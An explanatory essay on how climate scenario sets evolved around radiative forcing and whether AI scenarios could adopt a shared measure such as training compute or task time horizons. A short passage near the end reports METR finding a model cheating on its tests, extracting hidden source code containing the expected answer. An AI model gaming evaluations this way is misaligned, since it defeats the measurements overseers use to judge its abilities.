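# Climate scenario frameworks as a model and a warning for AI scenarios

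## What climate scenarios are and how they developed

Climate scenarios describe how population, the economy, energy use and land use might develop over the coming century, and the greenhouse gas emissions that would result. Climate modellers use the emissions to compute future warming, which other researchers use to study crop yields, floods, disease or the cost of cutting emissions. Since 1990 much of this work has drawn on a small common set of scenarios, so that a hydrologist in one country and an economist in another can study the same future. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, produced the original set, and researchers have rebuilt it several times since. The system interests people who write scenarios for advanced AI because they too study a future that depends on decisions nobody has made yet.

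### Scenarios, forecasts, projections and baselines

A scenario is a coherent and plausible account of how the future may develop. A scenario set is a small group of scenarios designed for use together, and it should span a range of futures. "Plausible" is a weak requirement. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) is the design paper for the newest climate set. It counts a future as plausible if its likelihood is not negligible, and acknowledges that this is a subjective judgement.

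A forecast states what will happen or how probable each outcome is. The preface to a workshop report by the IPCC (2023) describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". A projection is the conditional result that a model computes from a scenario, such as how much the planet would warm if emissions followed a given course. The projection can be sound even if emissions never follow that course.

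A baseline is the scenario against which researchers measure the effect of a policy or an event. To estimate how much warming a carbon tax would avoid, for example, they must first estimate how warm the world would get without the tax. A no-policy baseline leaves out all climate policies, even those already adopted, while a current-policy baseline keeps existing policies in force and adds none. The difference hardly mattered in 1990, when there was little climate policy, but it has grown as governments have passed climate laws. The label "business as usual" makes this difference easy to miss, because people use it both for a no-policy baseline and for the future they think most likely.

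Researchers settled on scenarios because they cannot predict policy. Emissions in 2080 depend on how many children people have, how fast poor countries grow, which inventions succeed and what laws parliaments pass. Climate research is also supposed to inform those laws, so a forecast of high emissions might persuade governments to cut emissions and then turn out false. *Health in the New Scenarios for Climate Change Research* explains that the accounts of society underlying the scenarios must leave out climate policy and climate damage, because the studies are meant to examine them. It notes that the resulting societies may be unrealistic, since they develop through a century of warming without being significantly affected by it.

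Some researchers have tried to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to, on the ground that probabilistic projections need methodological choices and judgements that the research community does not widely share. That is a fair reason, but someone designing a flood barrier with five scenarios of unstated likelihood still has to choose among them, and the history below suggests that users choose badly.

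### From storyline to impact study

The work begins with a storyline, a few pages of prose about how the world develops. According to *The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015), the paper that set out the current storylines, the prose covers matters that are hard to project in numbers, such as the quality of institutions or political stability, and gives the reasons the numbers belong together. Demographers and economists then add the numbers, chiefly for population, education, urbanization and income.

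Those figures go into an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy, the energy system, land use and emissions. From population and income, the model calculates how much energy and food people will want and which fuels, power plants and crops will supply them. Many of these models look for the lowest-cost combination. The chapter *Scenarios* (2022), in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, counts about 30 integrated assessment models in the IPCC's fifth assessment, mostly from Europe, the United States and Japan. Two teams that start from the same storyline will still get different emissions, because their models treat technology and land differently. Coordinators therefore choose one model run, called the marker scenario, to represent the storyline for all users. They do this for convenience, and the choice does not mean that the run is more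 likely than the others.

The output is a long table of emissions by gas, region and decade, which a climate model cannot use directly. The modellers first adjust the figures to join smoothly onto recorded emissions, because an abrupt jump in the scenario's first year would disturb the simulated atmosphere. They then spread the regional totals of air pollutants over a map grid, since soot over India has different effects from soot over Canada. Some climate models take carbon dioxide emissions as input and calculate how much the oceans and forests absorb. Others need concentrations, which a simpler and faster model calculates from the emissions.

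An Earth system model is a large, computationally intensive physical model of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation. It turns the emissions or concentrations into temperature, rainfall and many other variables across the globe. Modelling groups around the world compare their results through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and its ScenarioMIP project chooses the scenarios they run in common. If every group uses the same emissions, any disagreement between their results must come from the models or from the natural variability of the climate.

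Impact studies are the last step in the chain. Researchers refine the coarse climate output to local scale, correct its known biases, and combine it with figures for the society that will live in that climate. *Projecting long-term excess risks of major infectious diseases*, for example, applied four of the common scenarios to extreme weather and disease in Thailand. The social figures can matter as much as the climate ones. *Future socioeconomic conditions may have a larger impact than climate change* reached the conclusion in its title by pairing a single climate pathway with three different projections of society to study the nutrients that wash into the Baltic Sea.

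This process takes years. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that CMIP's sixth round took from 2015 to 2020 to get from the first emissions data to the final climate runs, and impact researchers could start only after that. By then, those years had already passed, though the scenarios treated them as future. The impacts volume of the IPCC's sixth assessment made only limited use of the new runs because too few studies had appeared in time.

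### Why the set is small

Integrated assessment teams can produce hundreds of scenarios. Earth system models cannot run that many, because setting up an experiment, running it and archiving the output all take a lot of computing. Each scenario added to the common list also creates work for every group that has to run it. In the sixth round, ScenarioMIP asked for eight scenarios in two tiers of four, and most groups concentrated on the upper tier.

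Researchers can roughly estimate the effects of scenarios they haven't run through large climate models. They can calibrate a simple climate model against the large ones and run any number of scenarios through it, as the IPCC's sixth assessment did to sort a large collection of scenarios by the warming they imply. Researchers can also scale the map of changes from an existing large run to match a different global temperature. The scaled map is an approximation, better for some variables than for others, so the few scenarios that get full runs remain the best source of detail on regional heat and rain. The people who choose those scenarios have a good deal of influence over which futures other scientists study.

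### SA90 and IS92

The successive sets of IPCC emissions scenarios since 1990 are hard to compare. *The evolution of the IPCC's emissions scenarios* (Girod, Wiek and colleagues, 2009) found that titles, classification, assumptions and methods all changed across the 1990, 1992 and 2000 sets. Most of the changes were made in response to criticism of the previous set.

The earliest set, SA90, came from an expert group that the IPCC's working group on response strategies formed in 1989. The United States and the Netherlands led the work, with one model each. According to the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios*, the chapter that presents the results, the experts worked backwards from greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere. They expressed all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. They specified that this equivalent concentration would reach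 twice its pre-industrial level by 2030 in the highest scenario, by 2060 in the next and by 2090 in the third, and would level off short of a doubling in the fourth. They then looked for assumptions about energy, forests and farming that would produce these results. In the highest scenario, coal takes a growing share of the energy supply, and carbon dioxide emissions rise from 6 billion tonnes of carbon in 1985 to 22.4 billion in 2100. In the fourth, they fall to 2.7 billion. The IPCC's climate scientists labelled the highest scenario "Business-as-Usual", so the phrase dates from the field's first set of scenarios.

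All four SA90 scenarios assumed the same economic growth and the same population, which approached 10.5 billion in the second half of the 21st century, according to the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios from the Response Strategies Working Group*. The experts had computed a lower-growth and a higher-growth version of each scenario, but then averaged the two. The published set could therefore show what policy might achieve in a given world, but not how much emissions would vary if the world turned out richer, poorer or more crowded.

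The IPCC asked for an update in 1991 and published it the next year as IS92, a set of six scenarios labelled a to f. They were the first global scenarios to estimate the full suite of greenhouse gases. At the IPCC's request, they included no new climate policy, so the wide spread between them came from assumptions about society and technology. In the highest scenario, carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry reached 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100, about six times the 1990 level. In the lowest, they were 4.6 billion tonnes, about a third below the 1990 level.

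A 1994 evaluation praised the IS92 scenarios but also listed their faults, which the IPCC later summarised. The most serious was that developing countries remained much poorer than industrial countries in all six scenarios. Their income per head started at 6% of the industrial countries' level and reached only 17% to 26% after a century, depending on the scenario. The scenarios also covered too narrow a range of carbon emitted per unit of energy, and some of their assumptions were out of date. They projected fast growth in emissions of sulphur, which forms particles that cool the climate, although new laws in America and a new protocol in Europe were already limiting those emissions. They also missed the drop in emissions that followed the restructuring of the formerly communist economies.

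The evaluation also criticized the scenarios' users. It had recommended that analysts use the full range of six, but many studies ran only IS92a, often calling it "business as usual". IS92a was near the middle for global population, growth and carbon dioxide, but not in other respects, such as some of its regional assumptions. The evaluation found no objective basis for calling any of the six more likely than another.

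### The Special Report on Emissions Scenarios

In 1996 the IPCC decided to start again, which led to the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES). More than 50 authors from 18 countries wrote it, with six modelling teams. Its main innovation was the storyline. SRES used two axes, one from economic to environmental priorities and the other from a globalising to a regionalising world, and included a storyline for each of the four combinations.

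The summary for policymakers of the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* (2000) describes four scenario families. A1 is a globalised world of very rapid economic growth, in which population peaks around mid-century and falls to about 7 billion by 2100. A2 is a fragmented world of self-reliant regions, with slower technical change and 15 billion people by 2100. B1 has the same population as A1, but its economy shifts towards services, information and clean technology. In B2, people look for local solutions to environmental problems, and the population reaches about 10 billion by 2100. The income gap between rich and poor countries, which stayed open in the earlier IS92 scenarios, mostly closes in A1 and B1, where the ratio falls from 16 to less than 2.

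The modelling teams turned the storylines into 40 scenarios. This was too many for users, so the authors put forward six. Four of these are markers, one for each storyline. The authors had divided the A1 storyline by energy technology into a fossil-intensive version (A1FI), a mostly non-fossil one (A1T) and a balanced one (A1B). The A1 marker illustrates A1B, and the two remaining scenarios illustrate A1FI and A1T. The number six was partly the result of negotiation. The authors had sorted their scenarios into seven groups, and the IPCC merged two of them while approving the summary in Kathmandu in March 2000.

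Two of the A1 variants, A1FI and A1T, have practically the same population and very similar incomes, but their emissions differ enormously because the A1FI world burns coal, oil and gas and the A1T world mostly does not. Quite different societies could also end up with similar emissions. These model results depend on what the modellers assumed about technology, but a few consistent examples are enough to show that knowing what kind of society lies ahead does not determine how much it will emit. The finding weakened the link between storyline and emissions, and the next generation of scenarios deliberately separated the two.

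SRES presented no scenario as a best guess. It assigned no probabilities, called all six scenario groups equally sound, and advised analysts to use more than one family.

This time the complaints were about what the scenarios left out and how much computing they required. The IPCC's terms of reference had ruled out any climate policy, so none of the 40 scenarios assumed that countries would carry out even the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions cuts, and none was designed to show governments what a given limit on warming would require. *Internal consistency of demographic assumptions in the shared socioeconomic pathways* notes that SRES projected only the total size of the population. Researchers on impacts objected to this because the harm from a heatwave or flood depends heavily on who the people are and where they live. The work was also done strictly in sequence, so whenever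 the social scenarios changed, climate modellers had to repeat their computationally demanding runs. Yet the IPCC's *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions, Climate Change, Impacts, and Response Strategies*, the report of a 2007 expert meeting, observes that the changes seldom altered the simulated climate detectably.

### The Representative Concentration Pathways

By the time of that meeting, the IPCC had handed scenario development over to the research community. More than 130 participants gathered in Noordwijkerhout in the Netherlands and agreed to start in the middle of the chain, by taking a few pathways of greenhouse gas concentrations from the existing literature and giving them to climate modellers straight away. Other teams could write new storylines while the climate models were running.

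The organisers called these courses Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs. A review of 324 published scenarios found 37, from seven modelling teams, that met the selection criteria, and four became RCPs. Two of the criteria reflected experience with earlier sets. The organisers wanted an even number of pathways, so that nobody would take a middle one for the best guess, and they wanted the pathways far enough apart for the climate results to differ clearly. Each pathway is named after its approximate radiative forcing in 2100, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. The four are RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6 and RCP8.5.

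The lowest pathway was nearly excluded because only one model of the relevant kind had produced it and no other had replicated it. Policymakers at the meeting wanted a pathway with very low forcing, and the meeting accepted this one on condition that a review panel found it scientifically suitable, which the panel did. RCP8.5, the highest pathway, was high even among scenarios without climate policy, lying near the 90th percentile of those published.

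The RCPs fixed the main defect of SRES by covering the range from strong climate policy to none. But each came from a different integrated assessment model with its own assumptions about population and the economy, so the difference between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 reflects differences between models and between assumed societies as well as the effect of policy. The pathways also lacked a common account of how well people could cope with the warming.

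### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

The missing accounts of society, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), took until about 2016 to complete. O'Neill and colleagues started from the outcomes they wanted to cover, whereas most scenario writers pick some driving forces and see where these lead. The outcomes were how hard it would be for a society to cut its emissions (the challenge to mitigation) and to live with a changed climate (the challenge to adaptation). Four SSPs cover the four combinations of high and low challenges, and a fifth is intermediate on both. O'Neill and colleagues then asked experts what makes each challenge harder or easier, combined the answers into storylines, and revised any storyline that didn't match its intended combination. They also posted drafts for comment and received 38 pages from 18 reviewers.

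- SSP1, Sustainability, has low challenges to both mitigation and adaptation. Inequality falls, technology becomes cleaner and people use less energy and material, which leaves fewer emissions to cut and fewer people too poor to protect themselves.
- SSP2, Middle of the Road, has moderate challenges to both. Past trends continue, countries develop at uneven rates, and world population levels off in the second half of the century.
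- SSP3, Regional Rivalry, has high challenges to both. Countries turn inward, gaps in income and education widen, and governments cooperate too little to deal with problems beyond their own region.
- SSP4, Inequality, has low challenges to mitigation and high challenges to adaptation. A prosperous, well-connected minority commands the technology needed to cut emissions, while a large poor population has little with which to defend itself against the climate.
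- SSP5, Fossil-fuelled Development, has high challenges to mitigation and low challenges to adaptation. The world grows rich and well educated on coal, oil and gas, so it has a great deal of carbon to eliminate and plenty of money for sea walls and hospitals.

These placements are assumptions. O'Neill and colleagues say they chose the driving forces based on the best current hypotheses, to be tested as researchers use the pathways, and they are least sure about what makes adaptation hard. If a study finds that people in SSP3 would struggle to adapt to rising seas, that result partly reflects the assumptions built into the pathway.

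The SSPs contain no new climate policy. Modellers add it afterwards, usually as a carbon price, and can so bring the same society to a lower level of forcing. This fixes the problem with the RCPs, because two scenarios built on the same SSP with the same model differ only in policy. The labels now used throughout climate research combine an SSP with a forcing level for this reason.

In the name SSP5-8.5, "SSP5" refers to the rich society that runs on fossil fuels, and "8.5" is the approximate radiative forcing in 2100 in watts per square metre, which is sometimes mistaken for degrees of warming. To produce the scenario, a modelling team feeds the population and income of SSP5 into an integrated assessment model and imposes no carbon price. In the model, the large demand for energy is met mainly with fossil fuels, emissions climb, and by 2100 the accumulated gases trap about 8.5 watts more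 per square metre than before industrialisation. Earth system models then compute the resulting climate. If the team ran SSP5 again with a carbon price, the new scenario's name would still begin with "SSP5" but end in a smaller number. The older label RCP8.5 has the same forcing level but does not refer to any SSP. Some papers omit the punctuation, including the Thai disease study, which uses "SSP585".

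For the sixth round of CMIP, ScenarioMIP selected eight such pairings of a society with a forcing level, and the IPCC based the climate projections in its sixth assessment on them. In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues published a new set that replaced them.

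## Radiative forcing as the shared measure of climate scenarios

Researchers had named scenarios after forcing levels since the RCPs, but Van Vuuren and colleagues stopped doing so in the 2026 set. Until then, forcing had linked the work of climate modellers and social scientists, because they could agree on a forcing level without agreeing on much else about the future.

### The physics and the formula

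The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface. To keep a steady temperature, it must lose the same amount to space as infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases absorb some of that radiation and re-emit part of it downwards, so when their concentration rises, less energy leaves than arrives. Radiative forcing is the size of this imbalance before the surface has warmed. The planet then heats up until the outgoing radiation matches the incoming sunlight again. How far it warms for a given forcing depends on feedbacks, such as changes in cloud and snow cover, and the strength of these feedbacks varies between climate models.

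In 2025, long-lived greenhouse gases exerted a forcing of 3.59 watts per square metre relative to pre-industrial times, according to the *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026) from NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency. That is about 1.5% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Carbon dioxide accounted for 2.37 watts and methane for 0.57. The figure excludes ozone and aerosols (fine airborne particles that mostly cool the planet), so it isn't the total forcing.

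For carbon dioxide alone, a short formula gives a good approximation:

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

ΔF is the forcing in watts per square metre, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide, C₀ is the starting concentration, and ln is the natural logarithm. *New estimates of radiative forcing due to well mixed greenhouse gases* (Myhre, Highwood and colleagues, 1998) derived the constant from detailed models of how radiation passes through the atmosphere, and the IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 adopted it. Forcing rises with the logarithm of concentration because carbon dioxide already absorbs nearly all the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best. Extra gas absorbs mainly at the edges of that band, so each added tonne adds slightly less forcing than the one before.

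Before industrialisation the air held about 278 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Doubling that to 556 produces a forcing of 5.35 × ln(2), or about 3.7 watts per square metre. Doubling it again, to 1,112, adds another 3.7. A forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre corresponds to about 1,360 parts per million, because 8.5 divided by 5.35 is 1.589, the number whose natural logarithm is 1.589 is about 4.9, and 4.9 times 278 is about 1,360.

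That figure is a CO2-equivalent, as in the SA90 scenarios, and covers particles as well as gases. The actual carbon dioxide concentration is normally lower. In 2025 it was about 426 parts per million, while NOAA's CO2-equivalent for all the long-lived gases was 544. The formula also gives values close to the CO2-equivalents that *Representative Concentration Pathways* lists for the RCPs.

| Pathway | Forcing (watts per square metre) | CO2-equivalent from the formula (parts per million) | Published CO2-equivalent (parts per million) |
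|---|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6, at its peak | 3 | 487 | about 490 |
| RCP4.5 | 4.5 | 645 | about 650 |
| RCP6 | 6 | 853 | about 850 |
| RCP8.5 | 8.5 | 1,362 | about 1,370 |

The approximation has been revised before, and it is less accurate at high concentrations. The IPCC originally put the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 4.37 watts per square metre, then cut it by 15%, mainly because of an error in how the old formula treated the cooling of the stratosphere. Newer estimates ranged from 3.5 to 4.1. More detailed calculations by Etminan (2016) agree with the IPCC's value to within 1% for the rise in carbon dioxide between 1750 and 2011, but are about 10% higher at 2,000 parts per million. NOAA now uses a longer formula that allows for overlap between gases.

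### Two groups working at once

The plan to run climate models and write the SSPs at the same time depended on radiative forcing, which gave both groups the same few levels to aim at, about 2 watts per square metre apart. *A perspective on the next generation of Earth system model scenarios* (Meinshausen, Schleussner and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the parallel process. Integrated assessment modellers looked for combinations of technology, economy and policy that would end at each level. Because the climate runs were not tied to any particular society, the last step was to combine them with the socioeconomic scenarios.

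The RCPs appeared in 2011 and the SSPs were not complete until about five years later, so climate modellers could start about five years earlier than if they had waited for the SSPs. But during those years, impact researchers had new climate projections without the new socioeconomic scenarios meant to accompany them.

### The matrix

Researchers joined the two halves in a table with a column for each SSP and a row for each forcing level. Each cell pairs a society with a level of climate change. Researchers can compare cells across a row to see how different societies cope with roughly the same climate, or down a column to see what more or less climate policy would do for one society.

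*The need for carbon-emissions-driven climate projections in CMIP7* (Sanderson, Booth and colleagues, 2024) describes the iterative calculation used to fill a cell. For SSP1-2.6, a team gives its integrated assessment model the population and income of SSP1 and connects that model to a simple climate model. If the forcing in 2100 comes out above 2.6, the team raises the carbon price or tightens the limit on emissions and runs the model again, repeating this until the result is close enough. All the teams used the same simple climate model, MAGICC, so that 2.6 would mean the same thing for every team.

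The society and the forcing target don't determine which policies governments use to reach the target. A world could reach 4.5 watts per square metre through an early carbon price in every country, or through a later and steeper one that starts in rich countries. All the teams therefore use shared policy assumptions, which specify, for example, how soon countries join a common carbon price and how far the price covers emissions from farms and forests. These assumptions fit the society, so in SSP3, where governments cooperate little, poorer countries join late.

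Some cells are empty because models could not produce the combination. Several models could reach 8.5 watts per square metre only under SSP5, since societies in the other SSPs do not burn enough fossil fuel even without climate policy. Under SSP3, models could not get down to 2.6 or 1.9. Many more cells have emissions projections but no full climate simulation, because the sixth round of CMIP could cover only eight pairings.

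| Forcing in 2100 | SSP1 | SSP2 | SSP3 | SSP4 | SSP5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach | simulated |
| 7.0 | – | – | simulated | – | – |
| 6.0 | – | – | – | simulated | – |
| 4.5 | – | simulated | – | – | – |
| 3.4 | – | – | – | simulated | simulated |
| 2.6 | simulated | – | out of reach | – | – |
| 1.9 | simulated | – | out of reach | – | – |

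*A dash marks a pairing that ScenarioMIP did not select for the sixth round.*

Impact researchers work around the missing simulations by reusing existing ones. Meinshausen and colleagues observe that they commonly take one simulated climate, such as that of SSP2-4.5, and vary the population, income and inequality of the people living in it. The Baltic Sea study did much the same. Researchers have also paired societies with forcing levels that, according to the models, those societies would not produce. Such pairings can help separate the effect of the climate from that of the society, but a planner should not treat the result as a coherent future.

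Researchers studying how to cut emissions used much less of the matrix than its design allowed. Of the 1,202 scenarios with a climate assessment in the database for the IPCC's sixth assessment, more than 90% used SSP2, the pathway with middle-of-the-road social and economic trends.

### Why forcing worked

Radiative forcing combines into one number the effects of carbon dioxide, methane, aerosols and other influences that otherwise have no common unit. People can therefore rank scenarios by their forcing and agree on a few levels to study.

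Radiative forcing also has a physical definition, so two economists who disagree about growth in India can calculate the same forcing from the same concentrations. Scientists can check the greenhouse gas part against measurements of the atmosphere. NOAA collects air samples every week at remote sites, knows the average concentrations of the main gases to better than 1%, and estimates the uncertainty of the forcing formulas at about 10%. The IPCC revised the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide without anyone having to rewrite the scenario storylines.

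Most important, much of the climate outcome depends on forcing, whatever society produced it. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a power station in Texas has the same effect as a tonne from one in Shanxi. One climate simulation, which takes a lot of computing time, can therefore serve studies of many societies. For example, modelling teams working on the 2026 set built versions of its High scenario on both the divided world of SSP3 and the rich world of SSP5, and Van Vuuren and colleagues report that the emissions could be reasonably similar. A common measure for AI scenarios, such as computing power, would need to affect the outcomes people care about to a similar degree.

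### What the number leaves out

The argument about Texas and Shanxi does not hold for aerosols, which fall out of the air within days or weeks and act mostly near their source. They can alter clouds and rainfall in one region while barely changing total global forcing. Land use also has local effects, and the RCPs combined it with forcing in ways that depended on the model. Cropland expanded in RCP2.6, largely to grow crops for fuel, and shrank in RCP4.5, where reforestation was profitable. The forcing totals left out changes in how much sunlight the land reflects.

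Meinshausen and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully separate a scenario's climate from its society for influences such as soot. Van Vuuren and colleagues are less troubled, because climate models still give conflicting estimates of the regional effects. That uncertainty justifies leaving those effects out of the shared design for now, but someone studying the monsoon still has to know where the soot came from.

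A forcing level for 2100 also doesn't show how forcing changes before then. In RCP2.6, forcing climbs to about 3 watts per square metre around mid-century and then declines to 2.6 by 2100. A scenario in which forcing rose directly to 2.6 and stayed there would have the same label, but its ice sheets and oceans would have been exposed to less warming over the century.

Very different societies can produce the same forcing level. RCP8.5 came from a scenario with high population growth and low incomes in developing countries, whereas SSP5-8.5 describes a rich and well-educated world, so their prospects for protecting people from heat and floods are nearly opposite. The forcing level also doesn't show whether governments acted on climate change. Six watts per square metre could result from a middle-of-the-road world with no climate policy or a fossil-fuelled world with some.

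The labels were inexact even as descriptions of physical forcing. Earth system models calculate radiation differently, and Meinshausen and colleagues point out that models running a pathway labelled 2.6 did not all have a forcing of 2.6.

### From concentrations to emissions

The limitation that changed the system most concerns the carbon cycle. Modellers call a run concentration-driven if they prescribe the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and emission-driven if the Earth system model calculates it from emissions.

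Oceans and land now absorb about half of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel, and scientists are unsure how well they will continue to do so as the planet warms. Under the RCPs and SSPs, a simple model was used to fix how much they would absorb before the large models were run. Sanderson and colleagues argue that the resulting projections left out a dominant uncertainty about meeting the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting warming. They worked backwards from the concentrations in a scenario to the emissions that each Earth system model would need to produce them. For SSP1-1.9, the total emissions allowed between 2014 and net zero ranged from 200 to 280 billion tonnes of carbon. The highest total was 40% above the lowest, although all the models were nominally running the same scenario.

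Fixed concentrations can also hide an implausible assumption. In SSP5-3.4-overshoot, emissions stay high for decades, and then people remove carbon by growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. Sanderson and colleagues compared the harvest in the integrated assessment model behind the scenario with the harvest in three Earth system models. None of the three simulated enough extra plant growth to match it, even though they used the scenario's land-use changes. In a concentration-driven run, this shortfall does not affect the simulated climate, because the prescribed concentrations already include the full carbon removal.

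For the seventh round of CMIP, Van Vuuren and colleagues ask groups to use emission-driven runs where they can. The change applies only to carbon dioxide, and methane and nitrous oxide keep prescribed concentrations in the core experiments. CMIP also asks these groups to run the Medium scenario with prescribed concentrations to measure what the carbon cycle adds. Models without a working carbon cycle can still take part using concentrations from simple models, but their results will probably span too narrow a range. In emission-driven runs, simulated carbon dioxide can drift away from the observed record, and Van Vuuren and colleagues want groups to report that drift rather than correct it artificially.

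A forcing level no longer makes sense as a scenario's name once each model calculates its own concentrations. The seven new scenarios are named for their emissions: High, High-to-Low, Medium, Medium-to-Low, Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) welcomes the plainer names and calls the old ones "somewhat enigmatic".

Meinshausen and colleagues had proposed much of this in June 2024, after a 2023 IPCC workshop in Bangkok. They wanted to replace the concentration pathways with "representative emission pathways", which would be named in words and have no attached storyline. Their categories included "no further action", which continues current policies, and immediate and delayed routes back to 1.5 °C of warming. They also suggested two counterfactual scenarios, one with emissions well above what current policies imply and one in which countries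 had started making serious cuts in 2015.

Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that their design shares key features with this proposal. They did not include the 2015 scenario, and their modelling teams still used SSPs to produce the emissions, mainly because the figures were readily available. But they call the societies in the SSPs illustrative and expect researchers to combine the climate results with other societies.

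Meinshausen and colleagues had also suggested keeping an older scenario, such as SSP3-7.0, so that researchers could see how much of any change in the projections came from new climate models and how much from new emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues did not try to match the earlier forcing levels, because they think CMIP's standard experiments are better suited to comparing generations of models.

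## Whether AI scenarios can have a shared measure

Forcing suited climate scenarios because it combined different influences into one number, had a physical definition and determined much of the climate regardless of the society that produced it. It also keeps its meaning over time, so 4.5 watts per square metre is the same imbalance in 2050 as in 2100. Writers of AI scenarios have five main candidates for an equivalent. Training compute, the computing work used to train a model, is an input. The length of the tasks a model can complete and its score on an index of many tests describe ability. The share of work tasks that AI performs and the rate of economic growth describe effects on the economy.

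### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed to produce a model. Developers can calculate it from the chips they used and how long the chips ran, so people who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on the figure. The compute used for leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, according to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The paper also describes the "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). These laws are patterns in past data and may not continue.

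Compute is hard to use as a shared measure because a given amount of it produces more capable AI over time. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $169 in 2026 would cost about $1 in 2028. Cheaper chips also lower this cost, so the estimate doesn't measure exactly how fast the capability from a fixed amount of compute grows. But a scenario defined by a fixed amount of compute would still describe much more capable AI in 2028 than in 2026. The IPCC's correction to the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide was much smaller, at 15%.

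Researchers can adjust compute for better algorithms, much as climate scientists convert methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent. The result is called effective compute. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI, uses this measure and acknowledges that it reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension, although an improvement may help large models more than small ones. Effective compute is also harder to measure directly than compute itself, because researchers have to infer the adjustment from how well models perform.

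The effects of a data centre also depend on its owner's aims and the laws it operates under, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever someone emits it. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. They also estimate that newly added capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A developer can use that capacity to train a better model or run more copies of an existing one, and a figure for training compute doesn't show how many copies are running.

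### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed a more intuitive unit, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself usually finishes much faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

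Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain the calculation. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software, and timed professionals attempting them. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's value for the 29% of tasks without usable measurements. The model then attempts each task several times while a program marks the results. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

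log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so log₂(t) equals α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. Raising α/β from 7 to 8 doubles the horizon from 128 to 256 minutes.

METR's Ajeya Cotra gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Hobbs and colleagues put the doubling time at seven months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) puts it at four. The difference is large over the length of a scenario. Starting from 12 hours, two years of doubling every seven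 months gives about 130 hours, or about three working weeks, while doubling every four months gives 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks.

Even the starting point is uncertain. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the suite contained few tasks that the model could not do. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A month later, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the full title they also describe these capabilities as "getting harder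 to measure".

Some of the difficulty comes from the models' behaviour. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the cheating.

The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon value, which is awkward for scenario writers who want to define a scenario by such a value.

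Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal gains either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They mention a comparison between METR's chart and the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and note that the time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity.

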